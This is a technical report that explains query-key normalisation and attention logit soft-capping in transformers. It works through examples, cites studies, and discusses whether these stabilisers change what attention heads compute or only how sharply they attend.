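# QK-norm and attention logit soft-capping: do they change what attention heads compute or only how sharply they attend?

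## What do QK-norm and soft-capping do, and what is being asked about them?

Query-key normalisation (QK-norm) and attention logit soft-capping are two small changes to the transformer, the neural network architecture behind most large language models. Engineers add them to keep training stable. Both act inside the attention layers, where the network computes a score for pairs of tokens (the words or word fragments in its input) and turns those scores into weights. The scores can grow very large during training, and training runs sometimes fail when they do. QK-norm rescales the vectors from which the network computes the scores, while soft-capping squashes the scores themselves into a fixed range.

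QK-norm and soft-capping can each change the attention weights. It is much less clear whether training with one of them produces heads that compute the same things but attend less sharply, or heads that compute different things. The answer matters to interpretability researchers because a finding about attention in a model without QK-norm may not hold in a model with it.

### One attention head, step by step

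An attention layer contains several parallel heads. Each head multiplies the vector $x_i$, which represents token $i$ at that layer, by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Loosely, the query encodes what kind of token would be useful to position $i$, the key encodes what kind of token is there, and the value is the content that other positions can copy.

The head then takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by the square root of the head dimension $d_h$, the length of these vectors:

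$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The number $z_{ij}$ is an attention logit. A language model that writes from left to right computes it only for token $i$ itself and the tokens before it. The softmax function turns one query's logits into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{z_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

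The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (Henry, Dachapally et al., 2020) gives the example of the logits 760, 752 and 750, which produce the same weights as 12, 4 and 2. The top token gets more than 99.9% of the weight, even though 760 and 752 are within about 1% of each other.

Attention entropy measures how widely one query's weights spread:

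$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

The entropy of the attention weights is zero when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when $n$ tokens share the weight equally. As an example, we can start with four tokens whose logits are 2, 1, 0 and −1 and multiply all four by five.

| Token | Logit | Weight | Logit × 5 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.644 | 10 | 0.9933 |
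| B | 1 | 0.237 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| C | 0 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| D | −1 | 0.032 | −5 | 0.0000003 |
| Entropy | | 0.95 | | 0.04 |

With the moderate logits, the entropy is 0.283 + 0.341 + 0.213 + 0.110, or about 0.95, out of a maximum of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the tokens that receive substantial weight, here about 2.6. After the multiplication, the entropy is 0.04 and the count is 1.04, so the head's output is almost purely the value of token A. The ranking of the tokens does not change. Making the query vector five times as long would have exactly the same effect, as would dividing all of the query's logits by a temperature of 0.2. Researchers use the term entropy collapse when nearly all the weight goes to one token like this. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues,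 2023) traces the term to work by Zhai and colleagues.

### QK-norm

Most current versions of QK-norm use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

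$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)} \odot g, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} x_m^2}$$

Here $g$ is the gain, a learned multiplier for each channel, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. (In practice a tiny constant under the root prevents division by zero.) A model with QK-norm applies this to the queries and keys, then computes the logits from the results as before. With a gain of one, the two-entry queries (3, 4) and (15, 20) both become (0.85, 1.13), so the fivefold lengthening that collapsed the entropy in the example above has no effect.

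What counts as "the vector" varies. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, in *Cracks in the Foundation*, write out both common forms. In headwise QK-norm, each head $h$ normalises its own queries and keys:

$$\hat{Q}_h = \frac{Q_h}{\text{RMS}(Q_h)}\,\gamma^Q_h, \qquad \hat{K}_h = \frac{K_h}{\text{RMS}(K_h)}\,\gamma^K_h$$

In layerwise QK-norm, the layer normalises the long vector that contains the queries of all $H$ heads, before it splits that vector up:

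$$\hat{Q} = \gamma^Q \, \frac{[Q_1, \dots, Q_H]}{\text{RMS}([Q_1, \dots, Q_H])}$$

It normalises the keys in the same way, with their own gain.

The layerwise form fixes only the total length of a token's query across heads, so the query can still be longer in one head than in another. The gain also differs between implementations. Bertsch and colleagues define a separate gain for each head. Raschka, who writes guides to model architectures, gives code in which all the heads of a layer share one head-sized gain. *IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) uses a single learned number. All three apply the same gain to every token.

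Henry and colleagues introduced QK-norm for machine translation between languages with little training data. Their version scaled each query and key to length one, which turns the dot product into a cosine, and then multiplied by a learned number $g$ instead of dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$. The multiplication was needed because cosines lie between −1 and 1, a range too narrow for the softmax to largely exclude any token. They started $g$ at $\log_2(L^2 - L)$, where $L$ is the 97.5th percentile of training sequence lengths. This gives about 12.4 when $L$ is 75 tokens. On five language pairs, this change and a switch to ordinary LayerNorm elsewhere in the network together raised translation quality by an average of 0.928 BLEU points, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

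Three years later, the main reason for using QK-norm became stabilizing the training of large models. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reports that the training loss of image models with around 8 billion parameters diverged after a few thousand steps. It attributes this to extremely large attention logits, which had driven the attention entropy close to zero. Applying LayerNorm to the queries and keys, an idea the paper credits to Gilmer and colleagues, prevented the divergence.

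QK-norm is now common in open language models. Bertsch and colleagues report that Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, use the layerwise form, while Alibaba's Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 3 and the community-built Marin 32B use the headwise form. Raschka adds MiniMax M2, which uses a per-head variation, and Qwen3-Next, which uses a zero-centred one. However, Cohere left QK-norm out of its model Tiny Aya because, as one of the developers told Raschka, it could interact badly with long contexts.

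### Soft-capping

Soft-capping leaves the queries and keys alone and passes each logit through a curve that flattens out:

$$z \leftarrow c \cdot \tanh(z/c)$$

With the cap $c$ at 50, a logit of 10 becomes 9.87, a logit of 50 becomes 38.1, and a logit of 100 becomes 48.2. Ordinary logits barely change, and all capped logits stay between −50 and 50.

Soft-capping comes from work on route planning. In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Pham and colleagues (2016) trained a network to find short tours through a set of cities. At each step the network scored the remaining cities, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities. To encourage exploration, they replaced each score $u$ with $C \tanh(u)$, and wrote that the constant $C$ controls the range of the logits "and hence the entropy" of the distribution. Their formula doesn't divide $u$ by $C$ inside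 the tanh, so it changes small scores as well as large ones. With $C$ at 10, for example, a score of 2 becomes 9.6. Soft-capping was therefore meant to control entropy from the start, though the distribution was over cities to visit next rather than tokens to attend to.

Google DeepMind brought soft-capping into a widely used family of language models. *Gemma 2* (2024) caps the logits in every attention layer at 50 and the final logits, from which the model computes next-token probabilities, at 30. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that QK-norm replaced soft-capping in the next generation. *Limite 1B* (2026) still uses a cap on the output logits, and its 48-layer model passes them through a shifted sigmoid, a relative of Gemma 2's tanh. Capping the output logits does not act on the attention weights, so the rest of the discussion covers only attention logits.

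### Three ways to change a model

Suppose we train two models, one with a stabiliser and one without, and average attention entropy is higher in the model with the stabiliser. That difference could have several quite different explanations.

The mildest change is to sharpness alone, which this report calls an "entropy change". The heads rank the same tokens in the same order but spread the weight more evenly among them. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) interprets soft-capping as this kind of change, an adaptive control of the softmax temperature. For logits spread uniformly with a magnitude of 40, a cap of 10 gives nearly the same weights as scaling the logits down to a magnitude of 10.

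A stabiliser could also restrict the information on which a logit can depend. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, start from the identity

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \|q_i\| \, \|k_j\| \cos\theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between query and key. The length of a query scales all the logits of that query, so each token can have its own sharpness. The length of a key scales the scores of one token across all queries, so a token can be prominent or faint for everything that comes after it. QK-norm removes most of this token-by-token variation in length, and the gain cannot bring it back because it is the same for every token. Take two keys that point in the same direction, one of them three times as long, with logits of 3 and 1. They receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12. After headwise QK-norm the two keys are identical and each receives 0.5.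 No temperature can do that, since dividing 3 and 1 by the same number never makes them equal. Tao and colleagues have a rival method to promote, but this part of their case is plain algebra. Whether trained models lose anything by it is a separate and empirical matter, because a network might learn to mark important tokens by the direction of their keys.

The most far-reaching change would be in which heads form during training and what they causally do. Interpretability researchers have named several recurring types. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what followed it, which lets a model continue a repeated pattern. A retrieval head attends to the passage being copied when a model takes a fact from its context. A sink head puts much of its weight on an attention sink, an early token, often the first, that draws attention regardless of its meaning.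 A stabiliser might make heads of one type rarer, move them to other layers, or leave them in place but change their effect on the output. To establish a head's effect, a researcher has to remove the head or overwrite its output and check whether the predictions change, because where it attends is not enough evidence.

"Mechanism change" can mean either a restriction on what a logit can depend on or a difference in the heads that form. Entropy measurements alone cannot detect either. If tokens A and C in the four-token example swap weights, the entropy is still 0.95, but the head now copies mostly from C. Two induction heads may also do the same job at very different entropies, for example if one puts 0.64 of its weight on the right token and the other puts 0.99 there.

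Henry and colleagues already conjectured in 2020 that unbounded dot products limit "the complexity of the patterns that attention heads can learn". They printed attention maps of four heads from a translation model with QK-norm beside maps of the same four from a model without it. The maps with QK-norm are visibly more diffuse, but this is weak evidence about mechanisms. Henry and colleagues called the comparison "obviously not systematic" and left the study of what heads learn to future work. The model with QK-norm also translated much better (24.33 BLEU against 19.4), and heads with the same number in two separately trained models need not do the same job.

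### Why the comparison needs matched runs

The released Gemma 2 models use soft-capping and the Gemma 3 models use QK-norm, but a difference in attention between the two generations is weak evidence about either method, because other changes could also affect attention. Gemma 2 alternates between local layers, which attend only to a window of nearby text, and global layers, which attend to the whole context, while Gemma 3 has five local layers for each global one. The context length also grew from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in all but the smallest Gemma 3 model.

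Matched training runs, which share data, budget and recipe and differ, as far as possible, in one design choice, remove most of these confounds. Tao and colleagues trained models with standard attention, with QK-norm and with their own method at five sizes from 190 million to 7 billion parameters. At each size, they kept the backbone, data, token budget, batch size and random seeds the same. Bertsch and colleagues built OlmPool, a pool of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These models share the same data in the same order, the same tokeniser and the same learning rate schedule, but differ in normalisation and a few other features.

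Even then the match is imperfect. QK-norm adds parameters, so a model with it cannot start from exactly the same initial weights as one without it. Bertsch and colleagues reused the shared part of the initialisation where they could and drew only the new parameters afresh. Sometimes a QK-norm model has no partner, because when they combined normalisation after each sublayer, as in Olmo 3, with attention that had no QK-norm, training consistently diverged before the planned 140 billion tokens. Two runs of the same architecture from different random starts will also differ head by head, so a difference between a QK-norm model and its partner is informative about mechanisms only if it exceeds that variation.

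## What could each stabiliser change in principle?

The formulas alone show which attention patterns QK-norm or soft-capping can alter in a model with fixed weights, and whether a change of temperature could do the same. They can't show what a network learns when it trains with the stabiliser from the start, because its other weights can adapt. The worked examples use invented numbers, and the arithmetic is this report's own unless a source is named.

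### What query length and key length do

With the dot product split into lengths and an angle, the attention logit is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\|q_i\| \, \|k_j\| \cos\theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the head dimension. Picture the logits as a grid with one row per query and one column per key. Query length then scales a whole row, and key length scales a whole column.

Since the softmax works on one row at a time, query length is a temperature that each query sets for itself. Multiplying a row by a positive number $\beta$ keeps the order of the keys but changes the entropy, at a rate that follows from the definitions of entropy and softmax:

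$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta \, \text{Var}(z)$$

This is the variance of the row's original logits, weighted by the current attention weights. Variance is never negative, so lengthening a query always lowers the entropy unless all its logits are equal.

Key length, by contrast, changes only one entry in a row. For example, suppose key A has a length of 3 and a cosine of 0.5 with the query, while key B has a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.8. The table assumes a head dimension of 128 and a query length of 22.6, so each standard logit is twice the product of key length and cosine. The QK-norm columns use the headwise form with a gain of one.

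| Key | Cosine | Length | Standard logit | Weight | QK-norm logit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 5.7 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 9.1 | 0.97 |

Standard attention gives more weight to A, while QK-norm gives more weight to B, and no temperature can turn one result into the other. If the query were twice as long, A's weight under standard attention would rise to 0.94, and if it were half as long, the weight would fall to 0.67, but A would still get more weight than B at any length.

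Lengthening a key raises its logit for queries with a positive cosine and lowers it for queries with a negative one. Key length is therefore not simply a token's importance, although Tao and colleagues come close to treating it that way when they describe it as how strongly a token attracts different queries. Because its effect depends on the query, key length also has no fixed relation to entropy. Lengthening the key with the highest logit concentrates the weights, while lengthening one with a slightly lower logit can spread them out. This fits a measurement in *Norm×Direction* (2025), which proposes a less compute-intensive kind of attention for vision models. In softmax attention, entropy fell strongly as query length rose, but key length had only a weak relation to how peaked the weights were.

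QK-norm therefore combines two operations with different effects. For fixed weights and a gain of one, normalising only the queries would change only how sharply each query attends, while normalising only the keys can change how a query ranks them. *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising only the keys, so that the cosine alone determines the ranking and each query's length can still adjust its sharpness. Comparing QUEST with full QK-norm could in principle separate the effects of the two operations.

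Any argument from measured lengths needs caution, because a key's length depends partly on where the origin lies. *AttentionViz* (2023), a tool for visualising queries and keys, relies on two changes that leave standard attention exactly as it was. One can multiply all queries by a constant and divide all keys by it, or add the same vector to every key. The added vector shifts all of a query's logits by the same amount, which does not affect the softmax output, but it changes the length of every key and its angle to every query. The location of the origin therefore makes no difference in standard attention, but it does with QK-norm, because normalisation measures length from the origin.

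### What normalisation removes, and why the gain cannot restore it

Let $u$ be a key and $r$ a positive number that stretches it. Leaving out the tiny constant under the root, RMSNorm gives

$$\text{RMSNorm}(ru) = \frac{ru}{\text{RMS}(ru)} \odot g = \frac{ru}{r\,\text{RMS}(u)} \odot g = \text{RMSNorm}(u)$$

Normalisation removes the stretch before the gain $g$ is applied, so only a gain that varied from token to token could restore it. A per-channel gain can still change the ranking of keys that point in different directions, because it weights some channels more heavily, but it applies the same weights to every token.

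Because of the small constant $\epsilon$, normalisation does not remove length completely. Tao and colleagues prove that the normalised vector still responds to $r$, but that the response falls as $1/r^3$ unless the vector is very short. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the value they used in training, doubling a key whose root mean square is 1 changes the normalised key by less than one part in a million. Length still matters only for keys with a root mean square of around 0.001 or less, so a network could in theory keep a token's attention logits near zero by making its key almost zero.

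The invariance also changes training. Rescaling a raw key no longer affects the loss, so the gradient with respect to that key has no component along it. The gradient can still turn the key towards or away from a query.

Headwise QK-norm restricts key lengths more than layerwise QK-norm. In a layer with 32 heads, the headwise form fixes all 32 of a token's key lengths, while the layerwise form leaves 31 free to vary. Under the layerwise form, A and B therefore need not reverse in a head where A's key is still longer. Tao and colleagues used a layerwise norm in at least their smallest QK-norm model. Shuffling that model's per-head lengths between tokens raised its loss, which shows that the model depends on this variation.

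Removing length also makes possible some attention patterns that standard attention cannot produce. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) studies keys that can never have the highest logit. If a key lies inside the convex hull of the other keys, the region they enclose, some other key has a higher logit for any query. Suppose four keys lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a fifth lies at (0.2, 0.2). A query of (1, 1) points in the same direction as the fifth key but gives it a score of only 0.4, against 1 for two of the others. If all the keys are scaled to length one, the fifth scores 1.41, the highest of the five.

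Vectors of equal length lie on a sphere, where no point is inside the hull of the others. The gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, where this still holds unless a gain is zero. In a four-layer language model with a width of 8, Brody and colleagues found that between 32% and 51% of the key vectors in each layer were unselectable without scaling, and that none were with it. They studied the LayerNorm before the attention layer, so applying the result to QK-norm is an inference from the geometry. They also expect scaling to matter less in higher dimensions, where few points fall inside the hull of the others, so the benefit is probably minor at a typical head dimension of 128.

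### Can direction do the work of length?

The case of A and B holds the weights fixed, so it may not describe a network trained with QK-norm. Such a network cannot use key length during training, and may instead learn to mark important tokens by the direction of their keys.

In principle, the network can do this by converting differences in key length into differences in direction. Each key gets one extra channel, with a value chosen to bring all keys to the same length. The channel is zero in the queries, so it adds nothing to the dot product. Key A already has length 3, so its extra entry is 0. Key B has length 1 and needs an entry of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83. Normalisation now divides both keys by the same number. B's cosine with the query falls from 0.8 to 0.27, while A's stays at 0.5, and A receives an attention weight of 0.93.

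*Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) uses a similar device, though not for queries and keys. In its hand-built transformer for strings of nested brackets, a feed-forward layer pairs each sine with the matching cosine. Their squares add up to a constant, so RMSNorm divides the vector by the same number at every position and preserves the information in the sine.

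The extra entry is a square root of a sum of squares, which the key projection can't compute because it is only a matrix multiplication. An earlier layer would have to compute something close to it. A cruder version needs no such computation. If every key has the same large component in the unused channel, say 10, then A has length 10.4 and B has length 10.05. Normalisation now divides both keys by nearly the same number, so A again gets more weight than B, at 0.67. The logits are smaller, but a gain about 1.8 times as large would bring A's weight back to nearly 0.80. With QK-norm, adding the same vector to every key can therefore change which key gets the most weight, whereas it has no effect in standard attention.

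Queries can recover their individual temperatures in a similar way. A unit-length query with a component of 0.8 in a channel the keys do not use has a length of only 0.6 in the remaining channels, so its logits are 60% of what they would be if it did not use that channel. Because queries with different directions can have very different spreads of cosines with the keys, Govindarajan and colleagues' claim that QK-norm constrains all tokens to have the same sharpness is true of the scaling factor but too strong for the attention weights.

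It is unclear how much information there is to recover after QK-norm. In most current models, a normalisation layer already acts on the input to the attention block, so a key's length depends mainly on how strongly the key matrix stretches the direction of that input. The information QK-norm discards was therefore already present in the input's direction. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) suggests that LayerNorm and the learned projections together already approximate normalised queries and keys in an ordinary transformer, and calls QK-norm "a useful but not dramatically important inductive bias". It infers this from the range of dot products that models learn, which is rather indirect evidence. However, Tao and colleagues found that shuffling key lengths between tokens clearly hurts a small model with standard attention, so the lengths in that model were not close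 to uniform.

The most direct demonstration of a drawback of QK-norm comes from a toy task by Govindarajan and colleagues. A transformer with one layer and one head receives a sequence of vectors, each with two parts. The first part is drawn from the same random distribution in all but one vector, and the model has to find the exception and report the label stored in its second part. About half of the training examples also contain an easier clue that doesn't generalise. Govindarajan and colleagues trained each kind of attention with 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, on five versions of the data and from five starting points. QUEST reached the correct solution in 58% of runs and the QK-norm variants in about 0%. Many of the QK-norm models were no better than chance. Govindarajan and colleagues attribute this to the exceptional vector standing out by its length.

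I wouldn't read much into this result for large language models. The task stores the needed information in vector lengths, which QK-norm removes, and a single-layer model has no earlier layer that could encode it in the vectors' directions instead. Their image-classification results are a better guide to deeper networks. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer with standard attention reached 72.6% accuracy, averaged over three runs. A version with QK-norm and one learned scale per head reached 72.5%, and a version with per-channel gains shared across heads reached 71.6%. Both versions fix the lengths of queries and keys, so most of the second version's one-point loss must come from something else, such as the form of the gain. QUEST reached 73.4%, so leaving query lengths free may help. These accuracies don't show whether the heads rank tokens in the same way.

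### How large can a logit get under QK-norm?

QK-norm limits attention logits, but the limit depends on the gain and on which vector the model normalises. With a gain of one, RMSNorm gives a vector of $d$ entries a length of exactly $\sqrt{d}$. In the headwise form, the logit is then

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\sqrt{d} \cdot \sqrt{d} \, \cos\theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}\,\cos\theta_{ij}$$

A cosine is at most 1, so no logit can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 11.3 for a head dimension of 128. Two logits of the same query can differ by at most twice that, 22.6, when one key points in the same direction as the query and another points in the opposite direction.

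In the layerwise form, a vector that covers $H$ heads has $Hd$ entries and a length of $\sqrt{Hd}$. The heads share this length as a budget. If a token's query and another token's key both spend the whole budget in the same head, the logit there can reach

$$\frac{\sqrt{Hd} \cdot \sqrt{Hd}}{\sqrt{d}} = H\sqrt{d}$$

For 32 heads this is about 362, far above the headwise limit of 11.3. One head can reach 362 only if every other head has a logit of zero for that pair of tokens, because the absolute logits summed over all heads can't exceed 362 for any query and key token. If the heads share this total equally, each has a logit of at most 11.3 in absolute value.

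These figures apply when each query head has its own key head. Many models instead use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys to save memory. Bertsch and colleagues give 32 query heads and 8 key heads as typical. With those head counts, the key budget covers only 8 heads, and the layerwise limit falls to $\sqrt{32 \times 8} \cdot \sqrt{128}$, or about 181.

The gains scale all these limits. If the largest query gain in a head is 2 and the largest key gain is 3, the limit can be up to six times as high. The formula doesn't bound the gains, so logits can still grow, but under QK-norm a few shared parameters set the limit on their size, rather than individual tokens.

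The headwise limit of 11.3 matters most in long contexts. Suppose a query is looking for one relevant token, whose key has a cosine of 0.6 with it, and every other key has a cosine of 0. With a gain of one, the target's logit is 6.8 and the others are 0. Among $n$ tokens, the target's weight is

$$a = \frac{e^{6.8}}{e^{6.8} + (n-1)}$$

With the unrounded logit, $e^{z}$ is about 887, so the target gets about 46% of the weight among 1,024 tokens but only 2.6% among 32,768. Each irrelevant token gets very little weight, but the longer context has 32 times as many of them. At 131,072 tokens, even a key pointing in exactly the same direction as the query would get only 38%.

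The QK-norm formula doesn't by itself force attention to flatten over long contexts, because the network can learn to widen the gap between the target's logit and the others. If it learns query and key gains of 1.41 each, every logit doubles, and the target's weight among 32,768 tokens rises from 2.6% to about 96%. The network can also leave the gains alone and turn the irrelevant keys away from the query. If their cosines with the query are −0.3 instead of 0, the gap widens from 6.8 to 10.2 and the target gets about 45% of the weight. Bertsch and colleagues measured higher entropy in models with QK-norm, but this must reflect what those models learned, including how large their gains became.

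The original method, from Henry and colleagues, sets the starting value of its learned multiplier according to sequence length. This multiplier has the same role as $\sqrt{d}$ here. For 75-token sentences it starts at 12.4, close to the 11.3 of a 128-dimensional head with a gain of one. For 32,768 tokens it would start at 30, and the target in the example would receive more than 99.9% of the weight. By this rule, a gain of one is a sensible starting point for sentences but is much too low for book-length text.

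A head with standard attention can sharpen attention for a single query, such as one used to find a distant token, by lengthening that query. With QK-norm, raising the gain sharpens attention for every query in the head, including those that should average over many tokens, unless they learn to point partly into unused channels. According to *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), common implementations share the gain across all the heads of a layer, so raising it for one retrieval head would sharpen attention in the others too. A separate gain for each head would prevent this.

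### What soft-capping preserves and what it compresses

Soft-capping acts after the dot product, so the lengths of the query and key still affect the logits. With a cap of 50, the standard logits of 3.0 for key A and 1.6 for key B each change by less than 0.01, and A still has the higher logit.

It stays ahead at any size of logit, because tanh always increases. If one logit is larger than another before the cap, it is larger afterwards. For fixed logits, soft-capping therefore never reorders a query's keys, while QK-norm can. (In the low-precision arithmetic of real training, two very large logits may round to the same capped value and tie.)

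The cap of 50 that Gemma 2 uses also permits extremely sharp attention, so entropy collapse remains possible. The cap shrinks the gap between logits of 100 and 50 to about 10, yet the top key still gets more than 99.99% of the weight. The gap between two capped logits can approach 100, compared with 22.6 for headwise QK-norm with a gain of one. A key with a capped logit of 38.1 would get practically all the weight even against a million keys at zero.

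The cap makes a real difference when several logits are large at once. Raw logits of 200 and 150 give the first key essentially all the weight, but after capping they are 49.97 and 49.75, and the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. A temperature could also produce this entropy change, but it could not reproduce the effect of capping three logits of 150, 100 and 0, which become 49.8, 48.2 and 0. The gap between the first two shrinks from a third of the gap between the first and the third to about one thirty-second of it, whereas any temperature would keep the ratio at one third. Soft-capping can give the leading keys nearly equal weights while still excluding the rest. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* describes soft-capping as adaptive control of the temperature, which is a good approximation for its example of evenly spread logits, but not in general.

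Unlike a temperature change, soft-capping also makes the attention weights depend on the overall level of the logits. Without a cap, softmax gives logits of 760, 752 and 750 the same weights as 12, 4 and 2. With a cap of 50, the top key in the lower set still gets 99.95% of the weight, but the higher logits all become almost exactly 50, so each key gets about a third. Adding the same vector to every key doesn't change the weights in standard attention, but under soft-capping it can push the logits into the flat part of the curve. This only affects heads whose raw logits are comparable to the cap or larger. A cap of 50 does almost nothing to logits below about 10 in magnitude.

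During training, the slope of the curve matters as well as its height. The derivative of the capped logit with respect to the raw one is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\left[c \tanh(z/c)\right] = 1 - \tanh^2(z/c)$$

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this slope on its way to the query and the key.

| Raw logit | Capped logit ($c = 50$) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 38.1 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 48.2 | 0.07 |
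| 200 | 49.97 | 0.001 |

The shrinking slope slows a logit's growth past the cap, but it equally weakens the gradient that would bring the logit back down. Even so, a head with raw logits around 200 can be easier to correct with the cap than without it, because a saturated softmax also blocks gradients. When two keys compete, the first key's weight $a$ changes with its logit at a rate of $a(1-a)$. For raw logits of 200 and 150, this rate is about $10^{-22}$ without the cap, which is too small to correct a mistake. With the cap it is 0.25, and multiplying by the slope leaves about 0.0003, which is small but usable. If the raw logits are 50 and 0 instead, the rate is practically zero with or without the cap.

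## Why do attention logits grow, and is low entropy the cause of failed training?

When a training run fails with very large attention logits, attention entropy has usually fallen close to zero as well. Dehghani and colleagues found both in their large image models, and QK-norm prevented them. Low entropy may cause the failure by making attention too sharp for the network to learn, in which case QK-norm works by keeping attention spread out. But large logits could also ruin training in other ways, for example by making each update change the model too much, and the low entropy would then be only a symptom. In that case a stabiliser could work without making attention more diffuse, and any difference in entropy between models with and without it would need a separate explanation.

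### Reproducing the failure in small models

Large training runs are too expensive to break on purpose, but Wortsman and colleagues found that small models fail in the same way as large ones if the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is high enough. They trained language models similar to GPT-2 on about 13 billion tokens of C4, a large collection of web text, using 100,000 steps of 256 sequences with 512 tokens each. They compared learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 for each model size, with and without QK-norm.

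To summarise the results for one model size, they defined learning-rate sensitivity:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\min(\ell(\eta), \ell_0) - \ell^*\right]$$

Here $\ell(\eta)$ is the final validation loss at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell_0$ is the loss before training, and $\ell^*$ is the best loss at any of the seven learning rates tested. The minimum caps each run's loss at $\ell_0$, so a single diverged run can't make the average infinite. For example, if a model starts with a loss of 10.4, reaches 3.0 at five learning rates, and diverges at the other two, its sensitivity is 2 × 7.4 / 7, or about 2.1. Sensitivity is zero both for a model that reaches 3.0 at all seven rates and for one that learns nothing at any of them, so Wortsman and colleagues advise reading it alongside the losses.

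Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With QK-norm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters still trained to a low loss at a learning rate of 0.3. When the learning rate was low enough for models to train without QK-norm, adding it made no discernible difference to the loss, though two models with the same loss may still attend differently.

With QK-norm, the models were still sensitive to the learning rate, and larger models were more sensitive. Wortsman and colleagues describe other failures that QK-norm does not address, such as a drift in the output logits late in training. They studied only slow divergence, not sudden loss spikes, from which training often recovers.

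Wortsman and colleagues still needed QK-norm at high learning rates when they divided the dot product by $d_h$ instead of $\sqrt{d_h}$, which makes every logit smaller by the same factor at the start of training. This makes sense if the queries and keys keep growing, because their dot products can outgrow any constant divisor.

Wortsman and colleagues then used attention logits to predict a failure in a larger model. They recorded the largest logit in the first layer at step 2,000, and every run in which it exceeded 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to this logit as a function of model size. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve crossed 10,000 at the next size up, so they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters and no QK-norm would fail. They trained it, and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

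The largest logit is therefore a useful warning sign, but anything else that grows with the logits could be one too. In a more direct test, Wortsman and colleagues rescaled the queries and keys of a 10-million-parameter network so that the largest logit was about a chosen value $\kappa$. Loss started to get worse when $\kappa$ was around 1,000. At 10,000, loss was higher than with all the attention and feed-forward layers removed, when the network can predict the next token only from the current one.

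Very large logits are thus harmful even when the queries and keys have a fixed length, but it is less clear that low entropy causes the harm. A head with a maximum logit of 100 can already give almost all its weight to one token, yet the loss got worse only at about ten times that level. This evidence is only suggestive without the entropy at each value of $\kappa$, because the network may have learned to keep most of its logits closer together.

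### Longer vectors, not better alignment

A logit can grow because the query and key vectors get longer or because they point in more similar directions. Wortsman and colleagues found that the lengths grew but the cosine similarity did not.

Wortsman and colleagues hypothesize that attention logits grow because they depend on two growing weight matrices at once. In most of the network, doubling a layer's weights doubles its output. An attention logit is the product of a query and a key, so doubling both the query weights and the key weights quadruples it. If weights grow throughout the network, attention logits should therefore be the first quantities to become too large. The hypothesis fits the measured lengths well.

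If the query and all the keys grow longer by the same factor without changing direction, the effect is the same as lowering the softmax temperature. The attention entropy falls, but the head still ranks the tokens in the same order. If entropy collapse happens this way, it is an extreme drop in entropy rather than a new attention pattern, and limiting the vectors' length would mainly prevent the head from sharpening a preference it already had.

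This is exact only if all the keys lengthen in proportion. A general rise in length can still be uneven, and if some keys lengthen more than others, their ranking can change too. The measurement also comes from runs that were about to fail, so it is weak evidence of what QK-norm changes in a run that would have succeeded without it.

Another experiment weakens the case for low entropy as the cause. Wortsman and colleagues replaced the softmax with a squared ReLU, which sets negative logits to zero and squares the others, and scaled the result according to the sequence length. The weights then don't have to sum to 1, so raising one token's weight doesn't lower the others. Logits still grew and training still became unstable, so training can fail this way without a softmax collapsing onto one token. Such a collapse might still contribute in ordinary transformers. Softmax weights can't exceed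 1 but squared logits have no limit, so the two kinds of attention could fail for different reasons.

### Does entropy collapse cause the failure or accompany it?

The strongest evidence for the entropy explanation comes from Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*. During training, they tracked the entropy of each query's attention weights, averaged over queries, heads and examples. In an image model, oscillations in the loss coincided with sharp dips in entropy. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged. They also saw low entropy and instability together in machine translation and speech recognition.

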